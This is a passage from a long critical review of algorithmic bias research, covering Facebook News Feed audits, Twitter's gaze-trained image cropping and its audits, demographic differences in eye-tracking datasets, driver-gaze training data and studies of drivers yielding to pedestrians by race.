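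Even if the difference between News Feed and People You May Know were certain, its cause would be unclear. News Feed ranks posts mostly from people already connected to the user, while People You May Know ranks people who are not yet friends. The two systems probably use different data and formulas. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automatic behaviour and that they cannot know how Facebook's algorithms work internally.

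The ratings also differ, because participants said which posts they wanted to see but only how well they knew each suggested friend. People know many colleagues and former classmates they don't want to befriend. The result for People You May Know therefore means that the system showed no detectable favouritism among equally familiar people, but its suggestions could still have differed from what users wanted.

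Close relationships might also explain the News Feed result. People may comment often on posts by relatives and close friends, who tend to be of the same race, and the feed may promote those posts because of the comments. The researchers asked 120 participants how they knew each author. Among posts by people who were not family, own-group posts still ranked 1.16 positions higher, with a standard error of 0.45. Family ties are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but this result doesn't rule out close friendship as an explanation. The same participants had rated how well they knew each author, so the researchers could have tested this too, but the published check uses only the family question.

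Another objection is that participants were being polite. Someone who prefers posts by their own group may not want to admit it with an interviewer watching, so the feed might reflect a real preference that participants hid in their ratings. Agan and colleagues give three replies. Participants didn't know the study concerned race, and none of the 50 whom the researchers asked guessed it. To hide a preference, participants would have had to keep a running tally of their ratings for each group across dozens of posts. Politeness should also have distorted the ratings of friend suggestions, where no bias appeared.

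The first reply is good evidence against deliberate concealment. The second is less convincing, because people can be a little generous each time they see a post by an out-group friend without keeping a tally. The third fails because people may feel some pressure to show interest in a friend's post, but they have little reason to be polite about whether a stranger looks familiar.

For some participants, the audit also recorded the ten posts they had most recently interacted with. Posts by people in the participant's own group made up 44.7% of the posts participants most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts in the feed, and 59.9% of the ten they had interacted with. Agan and colleagues take the rising shares as a sign of the double penalty. But the paper also reports that own-group authors wrote 60.1% of all the posts by people in the audit, and that participants rated both groups'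 posts about equally. The share among the most wanted posts should therefore also be close to 60%. The shares appear to have been counted in different ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that users' behaviour was biased.

Together, the audits are good evidence that in 2020 News Feed favoured these users' own groups more than the users said they wanted, but weak evidence that hurried clicking was the reason. A stronger test would change only the training data. Facebook could train one ranking model on quick reactions and another on written comments, then apply both to the same posts. This comparison should be possible on many platforms, since Agan and colleagues found in a separate survey of 576 adults that people give much more thought to some actions than to others on the same site.

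### When human bias has the opposite effect

Contrary to the assumption so far, a model does not always inherit bias in the direction in which people hold it. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) proves that in an important class of prediction problems, the more biased people are against a group, the more favourably the model treats that group. The direction depends on whether human bias affects the labels or the selection of cases for the training data.

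What a hiring model is trained to predict can determine whether it copies a manager's prejudice or reverses it. Suppose a manager accepts own-group applicants who seem decent but out-group applicants only if they seem outstanding. The company then trains a model to predict job performance from the records of the people it hired, which don't show what impressed the manager. The out-group employees will perform better on average because they had to clear a higher bar, so the model will learn to favour out-group applicants. The harsher the manager was, the more it will favour them. If the model were instead trained to predict the manager's decisions to hire or reject, it would learn to favour own-group applicants.

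The film experiments are of the second kind, because the label was the participant's choice. A working feed combines both. Its labels are clicks, which can carry the user's bias, but it collects clicks only on posts that an earlier ranking displayed. If that ranking showed out-group posts only when they were exceptionally good, those posts would have high click rates, and the next model might rank out-group posts higher. Which effect is stronger has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the fact that users are biased.

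### A larger version of the film experiment

The most useful missing evidence is a larger test of whether hurrying changes people's choices at all. The registry entry *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), which has the same title as the paper, describes two comparisons, each with 1,600 white men choosing five films. In one, the hurried group has five minutes, as before. In the other, it has one minute, because the researchers did not know how fast people must go before they feel stressed or choose automatically.

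On July 11, 2025, Agan's entry contained only one comparison. The second, with the one-minute limit, was added in an update on July 18, the last day the experiment was due to run. The entry does not show whether the researchers had looked at any results by then. If they had, and the five-minute limit had made no difference, a positive result with the one-minute limit would deserve more caution.

As of March 2026 the registry showed no results, and in May 2026 the index EconPapers still listed Agan and colleagues as a 2023 working paper. The registered design can detect an increase of 2.1 points in the own-group lead, the same as the estimate from the first experiment, but the true effect may be smaller. If it is nearer the combined estimate of 1.1 points, and the design was based on the usual 80% chance of detection, either comparison alone would miss it about seven times in ten.

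## Did image cropping trained on human gaze favour some people over others?

Twitter's photo-cropping program is easier to investigate than Facebook's News Feed. Facebook keeps its ranking formulas secret, so the audits of News Feed could measure a skew but not establish its cause. Twitter, now called X, described how it had trained the cropping program, tested it after users complained, and released the code, which let outsiders run it on their own pictures.

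### From faces to salient points

Twitter cropped photos in the timeline so that users could see more posts at a glance. At first it used a face detector and centred the preview on the most prominent face, or on the middle of the picture if the detector found no face. Many photos contain no faces, and the detector often missed the ones that were there, so Twitter replaced it with a saliency model, announced in 2018 in *Smart Auto Cropping of Images*. The announcement defined a salient region as one that a person is likely to look at when freely viewing the image, and then described the aim as centring the crop on "the most interesting region".

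*Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning* (Theis, Korshunova and colleagues, 2018) explains how Twitter's engineers built such a model. They started from DeepGaze II, an academic model that reuses a network already trained to recognise objects. They trained it on SALICON, a large dataset that uses mouse movements in place of gaze, and then trained ten versions on different splits of MIT1003, an eye-tracking dataset.

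These models were too slow for a site that received millions of images a day. The engineers therefore averaged the ten models' predictions for the SALICON pictures and trained a smaller network mainly to imitate the averages, a technique called knowledge distillation. This imitation had a weight of 0.9 in the loss, and matching the human fixations in MIT1003 had a weight of 0.1. They then pruned the small network by removing parts that took a lot of computing time and contributed little to accuracy.

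The program put the crop around the finished model's highest-scoring point and shifted the crop if it ran over the edge of the picture. If the left and right halves had almost the same scores, it cropped to the centre instead.

### The complaints and Twitter's own test

In September 2020, users began testing the previews. Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020) describes these experiments, in which users tried to find out why Twitter kept selecting white faces. The best-known test picture was a tall strip with portraits of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the US Senate, at opposite ends and white space in between. The preview had room for only one portrait, and it showed McConnell's.

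One such picture can't show a systematic preference, as a user pointed out at the time. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, who worked at Twitter, ran the test on a larger scale in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They collected photographs of people with Wikipedia pages and used the ethnic group and gender recorded in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, to sort them into four groups: 621 Black women, 1,348 Black men, 213 White women and 606 White men. They compared each pair of groups 10,000 times, each time joining one randomly drawn photograph from each group side by side and noting which contained the highest-scoring point.

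The cropping model favoured White women over Black men 63.5% of the time, the largest gap among the six pairings. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) summarised the other results as differences from an even split. The model chose women over men 58% of the time, 8 points above an even split, and White people over Black people 4 points above it. News reports such as Dave's (2021) *Twitter finds its AI tends to crop out Black people*, for Reuters, concentrated on these two averages. But the racial average combines a 7-point difference in favour of White women over Black women with only a 2-point difference in favour of White men over Black men.

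The published margin of error, 1 point either way, covers only random variation in the 10,000 draws. It doesn't account for the reuse of the same 213 photographs in all the draws involving White women. If we treat the photographs as a sample of the pictures people might post, a standard formula for comparing two sets of scores gives a margin of about 4 points for the 63.5% result and about 3 points for the comparison between White and Black men. The 63.5% result is still clearly different from 50%, but the difference between White and Black men could easily be due to which photographs were in the collection.

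Twitter declined to release the list of images in the collection. *Critique on “Image Cropping on Twitter”*, a post on the website of the machine learning researcher Vinay Prabhu, calls the conversion of ethnic groups into races arbitrary. It also raises questions about the tests Twitter ran before launching the model, because the company never published their data or results.

### Why did separate scoring reverse the result?

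Yee and colleagues then scored each photograph on its own and compared the highest scores. In this test the model favoured Black men over White men, and its preference for White women over Black women shrank. Its preference for women over men hardly changed. Both tests used the same photographs, so joining them in the earlier test must have affected the scores.

Yee and colleagues speculate that the reason may be contrast. Most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out, and the highest-scoring point was sometimes an eye, which tends to stand out more on a light face. Contrast could also explain the preference for women, whose faces vary more in brightness, partly because of make-up. In a small extra test, the model selected Asian faces over White ones 60% of the time and over Black ones 62% of the time, which they tentatively attribute to the contrast between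 dark eyes and light skin.

There is another possible reason for the reversal. The model that Theis and colleagues describe ends by rescaling its scores so that they add up to 1 over the whole picture:

$$Q(x,y) = \frac{e^{s(x,y)}}{\sum_{x',y'} e^{s(x',y')}}$$

Here $s(x,y)$ is the raw score of a point and $Q(x,y)$ is its predicted share of people's fixations. If the deployed model kept this step, each score measures how far a point stands out from the rest of its own photograph, so comparing scores from different photographs is misleading.

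For example, suppose the face in photograph 1 has a raw score of 4 and ten background spots each score 3. In photograph 2, the face scores 3.8 and ten background spots each score 1. If joining the pictures leaves the raw scores unchanged, the first face ranks higher. When the pictures are scored separately, the second face ranks higher, with 62% of its picture's total against 21% for the first. The reversal might therefore reflect how cluttered the photographs were, with no change in how the model scored the faces. Comparing the raw scores would settle this.

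### The same faces in a different format

If contrast with the background affects which face is chosen, the model should favour dark faces against white. Yee and colleagues cite an informal 92-trial experiment that Prabhu ran in 2020 with a standard set of portraits on a plain white background. The model did choose Black faces more often.

A larger test with the same set of portraits gave the opposite result. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, copied the format of the Obama and McConnell picture exactly, with a face at each end of a tall strip and a white block between them. They made 500 pictures for each pair of groups and ran them through the cropping systems of Twitter, Google and Apple. The table shows how often the crop kept each face, in the order the groups are named. Google's system sometimes kept the empty middle, so its figures add up to less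 than 500.

| Pair | Twitter | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| White woman, Black man | 448 – 52 | 99 – 299 | 111 – 389 |
| White woman, Black woman | 409 – 91 | 180 – 209 | 104 – 396 |
| White man, Black man | 294 – 206 | 128 – 265 | 137 – 363 |
| White man, Black woman | 244 – 256 | 193 – 196 | 115 – 385 |
| White woman, White man | 351 – 149 | 119 – 287 | 183 – 317 |
| Black woman, Black man | 269 – 231 | 120 – 294 | 339 – 161 |

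Twitter's model chose White women over Black men in 90% of these pictures, compared with 63.5% in the company's own test. Apple's model, also trained on records of where people look, chose the Black man in 78% of them.

The background alone therefore can't explain Twitter's result. The contrast between dark eyes and light skin might, but if contrast can explain a preference in either direction, that explanation needs a test that changes only the contrast. Prabhu and colleagues also warn against trusting any single number, including their own. They found that changing the proportions, lighting or background of the pictures could radically change which groups were kept in the crop, so a tester could produce almost any result they wanted. Twitter's model clearly ranked groups differently in particular formats, including one that its users were posting, but there is no good estimate of its average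 preference across the photographs on the site.

### A small lead and a rule that ignores its size

Yee and colleagues attribute part of the disparity to the rule that turns scores into crops. In photographs of several people, the faces usually have very similar scores, but argmax selection keeps only the highest-scoring one. How much this enlarges a difference between groups depends on how much one group's lead in score varies from picture to picture.

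Suppose each picture contains one face from group A and one from group B, and their scores add up to 1. On average A scores 0.51 and B scores 0.49, a lead of 0.02. One alternative to argmax is sampling, in which the program picks a face at random with a probability equal to its score. If the leads follow a bell curve, the two rules give these results:

| Typical variation in the lead | Argmax keeps A | Sampling keeps A |
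|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 51% |
| 0.02 | 84% | 51% |
| 0.10 | 58% | 51% |

In the last row, a difference of 2 percentage points in the scores produces a difference of 16 points in the crops. By the same reasoning, if White women scored higher than Black men in 63.5% of pairs, their average lead was only about a third as large as the typical variation between pairs. The audit counted how often each group scored higher, so it doesn't show how large the differences in score were.

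Argmax cropping does more harm when many people upload the same photograph. Every upload gets the same crop, so one person can disappear from every preview of a picture that millions of people see. Yee and colleagues theorise that viewers will start to associate the event pictured with whoever remains, and they suggest testing this with users.

Sampling would spread the exposure, but the same photograph would look different each time someone posted it, and some crops would miss the subject. If two faces had 30% of the total score each and the background had 40%, four crops in ten would centre on the background. Sampling only among the few highest-scoring points would avoid most of these failures. Averaging the top points, another of Yee and colleagues' options, can put the crop in the gap between two people. Neither method stops the model from scoring some people higher than others, and a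 narrow crop still leaves somebody out.

### Why Twitter withdrew the crop

Yee and colleagues would have objected to the cropping even if the groups had scored equally, because they argue that the meaning of a crop depends on what the picture is about. Cutting a dark-skinned person out of a photograph of software engineers means something different from cutting the same person out of a photograph of criminals, but a test that counts how often the crop favours each group treats the two cases alike. They also object to the idea that every image has a best crop that a program can predict from eye tracking, because cropping on that basis takes away users' control over how they present themselves.

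They compared several replacements, including letting users choose from a few high-scoring points, letting them mark the focal point themselves, and not cropping at all. Choosing a point gives users more control but also more work, and a very long or wide picture can become unreadably small if it isn't cropped.

Twitter had promised in October 2020 to rely less on the model. In March 2021 it began testing a change on iOS and Android that showed photos with standard proportions in full. In May it extended this to everyone, with a preview that showed users how a post would look before they published it. The company concluded that how to crop an image is "a decision best made by people".

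Other companies continued to offer saliency-based cropping. Prabhu and colleagues list tools from Google, Apple, Microsoft and Adobe in 2021, and note that Google and Apple had published much less than Twitter about how they trained theirs.

### Bodies, logos and the "male gaze"

Some users also complained that previews of women showed their chests or legs instead of their faces. Critics called this an algorithmic male gaze, after the film theorist Laura Mulvey's term for presenting women as objects for men to look at. They feared that the people who supplied the gaze data had looked at women this way and that the model had learned it from them. Gervais and colleagues' findings on how people look at women's bodies made this fear reasonable.

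The two main tests of this complaint seem to contradict each other:

| | Yee and colleagues | Prabhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 100 of men and 100 of women, from Wikidata | 336 of women at red-carpet events |
| How they chose them | Tall pictures with more than one high-scoring region | Tall, full-body pictures with logos in the background |
| Crops away from the head or face | At most 3 in 100 for either gender | 138 of 336 (41%) |

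Chance can't account for the difference, because a result of 3 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, and Prabhu and colleagues gave a range of 36–46% for theirs. The difference comes from the photographs. They had noticed that many of the pictures in the complaints came from award ceremonies, so they collected seven albums of similar pictures from Disney's official account on the photo site Flickr. The failure rate ranged from 19% at the 2016 Emmys to 79% at the 2016 ESPYs, an American sports award.

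The two teams agree about the cause of the bad crops. In Yee and colleagues' sample, the few bad crops centred on things like jersey numbers and badges. In the red-carpet pictures, the highest-scoring point was often a corporate logo, the name of the event or a fashion accessory, and the crop around it happened to contain the woman's body. Some good crops were also accidents, because the highest-scoring point was a logo close to the woman's face.

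This is evidence against the idea that the model had learned an objectifying gaze, which should have produced high scores on bodies even where there was no text. Yee and colleagues checked ten more pictures of each gender that showed bare skin, and again found the high scores on heads and jerseys. That sample is too small to rule out a weak effect. The red-carpet test can't show whether women fared worse than men, because it included no men. The model might have cropped out men's heads just as often if they had stood in front of the same logos.

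Yee and colleagues accept that cropping a picture to a woman's body can demean her even if a sponsor's logo caused the crop, since viewers see only the result.

Text attracts people's eyes, so a model trained on gaze data would learn to give text high scores. But Apple's model, which is also sensitive to text, kept to the face in all 336 pictures, even when Prabhu and colleagues combined it with Twitter's cropping rule. Google's model cut off part of the face in only three. Training on gaze therefore doesn't make this failure inevitable. Prabhu and colleagues caution that a test with seven albums and one crop shape doesn't prove that Apple's and Google's systems are better than Twitter's.

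*Critique on “Image Cropping on Twitter”* suggests that the Twitter model's unusual tendency to favour logos could come from pruning or from the "third-party saliency data" that Twitter mentioned in 2018 without naming it. Twitter wrote that it had trained the small network on this data together with the large models' predictions. Theis and colleagues describe using MIT1003, a public dataset, alongside those predictions, so the unnamed data may be MIT1003. If so, pruning and distillation remain as possible causes, and comparing the model before and after each step would test them.

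### What the bounty hunters found

Later in 2021, Twitter offered prizes to outsiders who could find further harms in the released model. The graduate student Bogdan Kulynych won with an entry about beauty filters. According to an Engadget report in the AI Incident Database, he found that the filters changed the model's scores and that the model favoured young, pretty, white faces. Altering a single face is a better test than comparing photographs of different people, because the background and the camera stay the same.

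NBC News' *Twitter’s racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find* reported that the model tended to pass over people with white or grey hair, people in headscarves and people in wheelchairs. The code project *twitter crop bias* tested the model on emoji of the same picture in five skin tones and found that it favoured the lighter ones. Using emoji removes differences in pose and lighting, but lighter and darker emoji still contrast differently with the background.

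The most informative entry about causes, Verő's *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, concerned wealth. It used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from more than 264 homes in 50 countries, each labelled with the family's income. For 31 kinds of object or space, Verő paired a photograph from the poorest quarter with one from the richest quarter and recorded which the model chose. She had expected it to favour the rich.

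The model favoured expensive versions of small objects, such as detergent, shampoo and books, but cheap floors, ceilings and walls. After looking at the saliency maps, Verő suggested that the model gave high scores to clutter, shiny surfaces and logos. Wealthier homes have more branded goods and fuller shelves, while poorer homes have more cluttered rooms. Her explanation rests on inspecting examples, and she ran out of time to test the other thousand or so categories. If she is right, the model could favour richer households in some categories and poorer ones in others without having learned anything about class, because these visual features are distributed unequally between rich and poor homes.

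Differences in contrast could produce a racial ranking in the same way, but those differences may themselves come from an earlier decision about whose face the camera should capture well. Yee and colleagues note that Kodak standardised its film using pictures of White women, so photographs of darker-skinned people came out underexposed.

### Is the part people look at the part worth keeping?

All these tests examine how the model applied its scores. None examines Twitter's more basic assumption that the part of a picture people look at is the part to keep. By 2021 the company was describing saliency as a way of prioritising "what's likely to be most important to the most people", which goes well beyond the 2018 definition.

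People who crop everyday photographs by hand tend to keep the parts that attract the eye. Other viewers look about 12% longer at the parts that people keep than at parts equally far from the centre that nobody keeps. The difference is modest, and people also prefer crops in which the eye-catching things are balanced around the middle. In these experiments, a small rectangle marked the subject of each photograph and every crop had to include that rectangle, so gaze helped to predict only how people framed a subject that had already been chosen.

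A cropping program has to choose which part of a picture to keep. *Critique on “Image Cropping on Twitter”* describes a case where it fails. During the 2020 vice-presidential debate, a fly settled on a candidate's head and became the most talked-about moment of the evening. The saliency model scored the eyes, nose and mouth highly, as it would for any portrait, and scored the fly very low. Anyone posting that picture would have wanted the fly in it. The post also points out that people's gaze moves around a picture over several seconds, whereas the model produces one fixed map, and that Twitter never explained which moment the map was meant to represent.

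### How much can be traced to the gaze data?

The gaze data are a likely source of the model's high scores for text, but it is less clear whether they contributed to its racial preference. Yee and colleagues state that they did not study this. Apple's opposite result shows that a model can learn from human gaze without favouring White faces, but it doesn't rule out the recordings Twitter used as a cause. Other possible causes include the object-recognition network, the distillation, the pruning and the test pictures.

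Researchers could test how the gaze data affected the model's crops by retraining it with different gaze data and changing nothing else. They would first need to show people the joined photographs and track their eyes. If viewers looked at both faces equally, the model could not simply be reproducing a general human preference for one of them, although viewers in the original datasets might have divided their attention differently.

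The researchers would then train one version of the model on the original data and a second on a copy in which the fixations on faces were divided equally among all the faces in each picture. The second model could still learn that people look at faces, but not that they look at some faces more than others. Pictures with a single face would also need adjusting, because a model could learn a group difference from the share of time viewers spent looking at the face instead of the background. The researchers would have to adjust those shares until they were equal on average across groups.

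The large models would need retraining too. When the engineers trained the small network, they gave the large models' predictions nine times the weight of the human fixations, so reusing the old models would pass on most of whatever they had learned from the original gaze data. Each version should be trained several times from different random starting points, to show how much the preference varies by chance, and tested before and after pruning.

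The final comparison should use several picture formats and the same faces on light and dark backgrounds. If the racial preference disappeared with the altered data, the gaze recordings caused it. If it remained, the researchers could repeat the comparison with a different object-recognition network, and then without pruning, until the preference changed.

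## Whose gaze is in the datasets, and what do driving and medical systems learn from it?

The large models behind Twitter's crop learned from two datasets that other developers of saliency models also use. MIT1003 contains the eye movements of 15 young adults, who viewed 1,003 scenes in a laboratory for three seconds each. SALICON is much larger and contains the mouse movements of crowd workers, who moved a cursor over blurred pictures.

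If older people or Black people look at pictures differently, a model trained on 15 young adults might predict one group's habits for everyone. MIT1003 can't show whether they do, because it includes no details about individual viewers. In *Human versus Computer Vision*, Sirotkina (2026) used eight other datasets that do include such details, covering 27,384 people aged 3 to 95. The largest comes from 12,056 museum visitors who used eye trackers installed on site. Sirotkina collected another herself, using webcams to track the gaze of 2,993 American adults as they looked at news photographs at home for five seconds each.

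### Would a group's own gaze make a better map?

Sirotkina tested six saliency models, four of them neural networks trained on human attention. On the news photographs, a blob at the centre of the image predicted gaze better than any of the models. After she corrected for people's habit of looking at the centre, the networks did nearly as well as a map made from the gaze of 256 other viewers.

Different groups looked at much the same places. Museum visitors aged 75 and over made 83.1% of their fixations in the quarter of the picture that one network ranked highest, compared with 84.3% for visitors aged 19 to 34. On the news photographs, the shares were 44.8% for Black viewers and 46.3% for White viewers.

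She also made maps from the gaze of a single group and compared each with a map from an equally large mixed group. She scored the maps by AUC, expressed as correct rankings per 100 pairs of places. For young adults in the museum, their own group's map ranked 0.65 more pairs per 100 correctly than a map that mixed them with people over 55. For the older visitors, their own group's map ranked 0.31 fewer correctly, perhaps because their gaze was more scattered. A map made from other children's gaze also did slightly worse for children under ten, and there was no detectable difference for Black viewers of the news photographs.

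These results make the reliance on 15 young adults less worrying, because a more varied panel would probably move the high points of the map very little. Text is an exception. Children aged 3 to 6 spent 6.4% of their viewing time on it, compared with 21.6% for young adults, though most children of that age can't read.

But the scores are averages over many pictures, most of which don't force a choice between two people. So viewers could consistently prefer one kind of face in photographs like those that embarrassed Twitter without noticeably changing the average.

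### How long people look

The groups differed more in how long they spent on each place. The table shows how much longer the first group took, with 95% intervals:

| Groups compared | Device | Extra time per fixation |
|---|---|---|
| Museum visitors, 75 and over v. 19–34 | Eye tracker | 22.5% (15.9 to 29.2) |
| Students, Black v. White | Eye tracker | 11.6% (0.7 to 22.5) |
| US adults, Black v. White | Webcam | 12.0% (7.3 to 16.8) |
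| US adults, 55 and over v. 18–34 | Webcam | 5.8% (2.3 to 9.3) |
| US adults leaning Republican v. Democratic, pictures on four topics | Webcam | 19.8% (9.1 to 30.6) |
| The same, pictures on immigration only | Webcam | 2.2% (−0.9 to 5.2) |

The museum result is the best supported. When Sirotkina kept only visitors without glasses whose tracker was accurate to within one degree, the oldest still took 18% longer, although only 30 of them remained. The evidence for the political gap is much weaker, because the gap nearly disappeared on the immigration pictures, which almost nine times as many people had viewed.

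Sirotkina calls the racial gap one of her most consistent results, because two very different samples both showed a gap of 12%. But the laboratory sample included only 29 Black students, and the interval around its estimate almost reaches zero. The webcam estimate depends on how the length of a fixation is defined.

An eye tracker measures how long each fixation lasts. For the webcam, she instead measured the time from the start of one fixation to the start of the next, which averaged about half a second. The fixations themselves averaged only 122 milliseconds. On that measure the racial gap is close to zero, with Black viewers' fixations 0.9% shorter (interval from 2.3% shorter to 0.5% longer). Older viewers' fixations were 1.7% shorter than younger viewers'.

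About three-quarters of the "time per fixation" on the webcam falls outside any fixation the software detected. The eyes need only a few hundredths of a second to jump between places, so for most of this time the webcam was probably failing to register a steady gaze. If it tracked some people's eyes less reliably, it would detect fewer fixations for them, and the time between fixations would look longer. Controlling for several measures of recording quality reduced the racial gap to 7.7% and the age gap to 3.9%. Both gaps remained distinguishable from zero, but these measures may not capture every difference in how well a webcam tracks different faces.

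### What fits into 1.7 seconds

Sirotkina then asked what people who look around a picture more slowly would miss when scrolling through a social media feed. Facebook reported in 2016 that people look at a post for 1.7 seconds on a phone. She therefore kept only the fixations that began in the first 1.7 seconds of each recorded viewing, and counted how many of a saliency model's five highest-ranked locations each person had reached. A location counted as reached if a fixation landed within a tenth of the picture's width of it.

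Black viewers reached 12% fewer of these places than White viewers, and webcam viewers aged 55 and over reached 14.5% fewer than those under 35. In the museum, the oldest visitors reached 17% fewer than young adults. Slower viewers make fewer fixations in the same time. In 1.7 seconds, someone who starts a new fixation every 485 milliseconds makes about 3.5 of them, compared with 3.1 for someone who starts one every 543 milliseconds.

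Pace explains only part of the shortfall. When she counted everyone's first three fixations, however long they took, the shortfall shrank to 4% for Black viewers but only to 10% for the older webcam viewers. Most of the older viewers' shortfall must therefore come from looking at different places.

Measurement error also affects the webcam figures. For the typical viewer, the error was 3.7 degrees on a picture 30 degrees wide, or 12% of its width. That is larger than the distance within which a gaze counted as having reached a place. The museum figures don't have this problem.

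The simulation would have two limitations even with perfect measurements. It gives everyone the same 1.7 seconds, but people control their own scrolling, and those who look more slowly may also scroll more slowly. It also compares groups under only one map, without comparing that map with any alternative. A person who reaches only three places will miss the fourth and fifth under any layout. An advertiser who puts the headline in the highest-ranked place may even help slower viewers, because they are more likely to reach it than lower-ranked places.

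### Is this a bias of the model?

Sirotkina's figures for Black and White viewers come only from the human recordings, so they don't depend on any saliency model. Yet she reports the difference in viewing time as "the bias of the model". A saliency model learns to predict where people look, and viewing time is not part of its score.

Bias more usually means that a model predicts one group less accurately than another. By that measure, one of the networks did worse for Black viewers than for White viewers by 0.5 to 0.8 rankings per 100, about a tenth of such networks' improvement over the plain centre blob. The racial gap was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing four characteristics. The age gap was larger in the webcam data, at 1.3 to 2 rankings per 100 in favour of younger viewers, but under half a ranking per 100 in the museum data.

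A better justification for her wording is how people use the maps. Companies sell them as a substitute for measuring real viewers, and a customer might take a bright spot to mean that everyone will see that part of the picture. This may be wrong for an older audience. The customer would be mistaken about what the map measures, and could avoid the mistake without retraining the model, by assuming that older people take in fewer places at a glance.

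Sirotkina proposes models for particular audiences that would predict where a group looks and for how long. She trained a network on gaze data labelled with each viewer's group, then tested it on new people. From a museum visitor's gaze, it could distinguish children from young adults with an AUC of 0.83 and people over 55 from young adults with an AUC of 0.68. The best of 20 copies trained on shuffled group labels scored 0.73 and 0.65, so the network had learned something about age. On the webcam fixations, it did worse than its best shuffled copies for both age and race. A second network, which used the raw webcam signal, beat its shuffled copies by less than 0.02 on each. There is a reasonable case for adjusting predictions to an audience's age, but so far almost no case for predicting a separate gaze map for each race.

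### What makes gaze datasets differ

Although groups of viewers look at similar places, a model trained on one gaze dataset often does badly on another. Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2025), in *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, measured this on five datasets, including MIT1003. Their score, the information gain, compares a model with a map that knows only how strongly people look towards the centre:

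$$IG = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log_2 \hat{p}(x_i \mid I_i) - \log_2 p_{\text{centre}}(x_i \mid I_i)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is a place where somebody looked, $I_i$ is the picture, and $\hat{p}$ is the probability the model gave to that place. A gain of 1 bit means the model typically gave such places twice the probability that the centre map did.

A model trained on all five datasets gained 1.03 bits on average. Training on one dataset and testing on another reduced that gain by more than 40%. Training on four datasets and testing on the fifth gave a gain of only 0.77 bits, which still left 58% of the shortfall seen with single-dataset training.

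Kümmerer and colleagues then kept the model's 26,460 parameters that all the datasets share and adjusted fewer than 20 others to the new dataset. The gain rose to 0.97 bits, closing 76% of the remaining gap. About 50 pictures with recorded gaze were almost enough for this adjustment, and even five to ten gave better results than averaging the settings from the other datasets.

The most important of these few parameters control the pull towards the centre of the picture and how much large and small details count. Others control how widely fixations scatter around an object and how strongly people prefer the most conspicuous things. The last of these multiplies all of a model's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. If a face has a raw score one point higher than a house, it is 2.7 times as likely to attract a fixation. Multiplying the scores by 1.5 makes it 4.5 times as likely.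 The best multiplier varied with how long the picture had been on display, so a model's estimate of how much more a face attracts people than a house depends partly on when the experimenters stopped recording.

This multiplication doesn't change the order of the raw scores, so by itself it wouldn't move a crop chosen by the highest score. It would affect a program that divides space or computing time in proportion to the scores.

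Kümmerer and colleagues think the differences depend largely on the conditions of each experiment. They didn't compare groups of viewers, but they say a future model could include differences between groups. Their results and the museum data both suggest that a developer worried about a gaze dataset should first ask how the experimenters recorded it. Who the viewers were seems to matter less, at least for predicting where people look.

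### How drivers' gaze becomes training data

Drivers have a task, unlike people looking freely at photographs. In *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention*, Palazzi, Abati and colleagues (2017) introduced DR(eye)VE, a dataset of more than 500,000 video frames with drivers' gaze. They wanted to estimate both what a person would attend to while driving and which parts of the scene are critical. Gaze recordings measure drivers' attention directly, but they show which parts are critical only if drivers look at those parts.

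Eight drivers wore eye-tracking glasses on real roads while a camera on the car's roof filmed the scene. *Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze* (2023) describes how the recordings became labels. Software mapped each gaze point from the glasses' view to the roof camera's view. Each frame had only a handful of points because only one driver had seen each stretch of road, so the dataset's creators combined the points from 25 frames. Those frames span one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres.

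Combining one driver's glances doesn't make that driver representative of others. *DADA* (2019) criticises the DR(eye)VE dataset for relying on eight people whose gaze differed widely, although Palazzi and colleagues found several patterns that the drivers shared.

*Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* (2017) took a different approach with BDD-A, a set of 1,232 videos from a crowd-sourced collection. According to *SCOUT+* (2024), the clips last about ten seconds and centre on moments when the driver braked, and at least four people watched each one in a laboratory. Several viewers are more likely than one driver to notice everything that demands attention, but these viewers only imagined that they were driving, so *CoCAtt* (2021) considers their gaze less credible.

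Some of the recorded attention is irrelevant to driving. *CUEING* (2023) found gaze on the sky and on trees even in BDD-A's averaged maps, and removed it by masking everything except objects that matter for driving. This probably improves the labels, but what the model learns to look at then depends partly on someone's choice of which objects are relevant.

Whether gaze data carries a value judgement depends on how it is used. *Gaze-Informed Vision Transformers* (2023) used DR(eye)VE to predict whether a driver was about to turn left or right, so gaze served only as evidence about the driver. *Where and What* (2022) used drivers' attention to guide object detection. An average BDD-A frame contained 10.5 detectable objects, of which 4.2 were in the drivers' focus. If a car gave priority to the objects in focus, it would deal later with a pedestrian whom human drivers tend to overlook.

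### Which pedestrians do drivers stop for?

Driving systems can also learn from what drivers do, and there is some evidence that drivers treat pedestrians differently by race. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, sent three Black and three White men to a marked crossing without traffic lights in Portland, Oregon. The men were in their twenties, had similar builds and wore identical clothes. Each stepped up to the kerb and waited, facing the traffic. Oregon law required drivers to stop only for someone already in the road, so the experiment tested courtesy rather than obedience to the law.

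Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017), in *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, repeated the experiment with men and women at another Portland junction, before and after the city painted a crossing there. The results for men at the two marked crossings were as follows:

| | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| First car stopped, 2013 | 56% | 49% |
| First car stopped, 2016 | 56% | 46% |
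| Cars that passed first, 2013 | 0.98 | 2.02 |
| Cars that passed first, 2016 | 1.50 | 2.05 |
| Average wait, 2013 | 9.8 seconds for Black men, 7.4 for White men | |
| Average wait, 2016 | 8.6 seconds for Black men, 7.8 for White men | |

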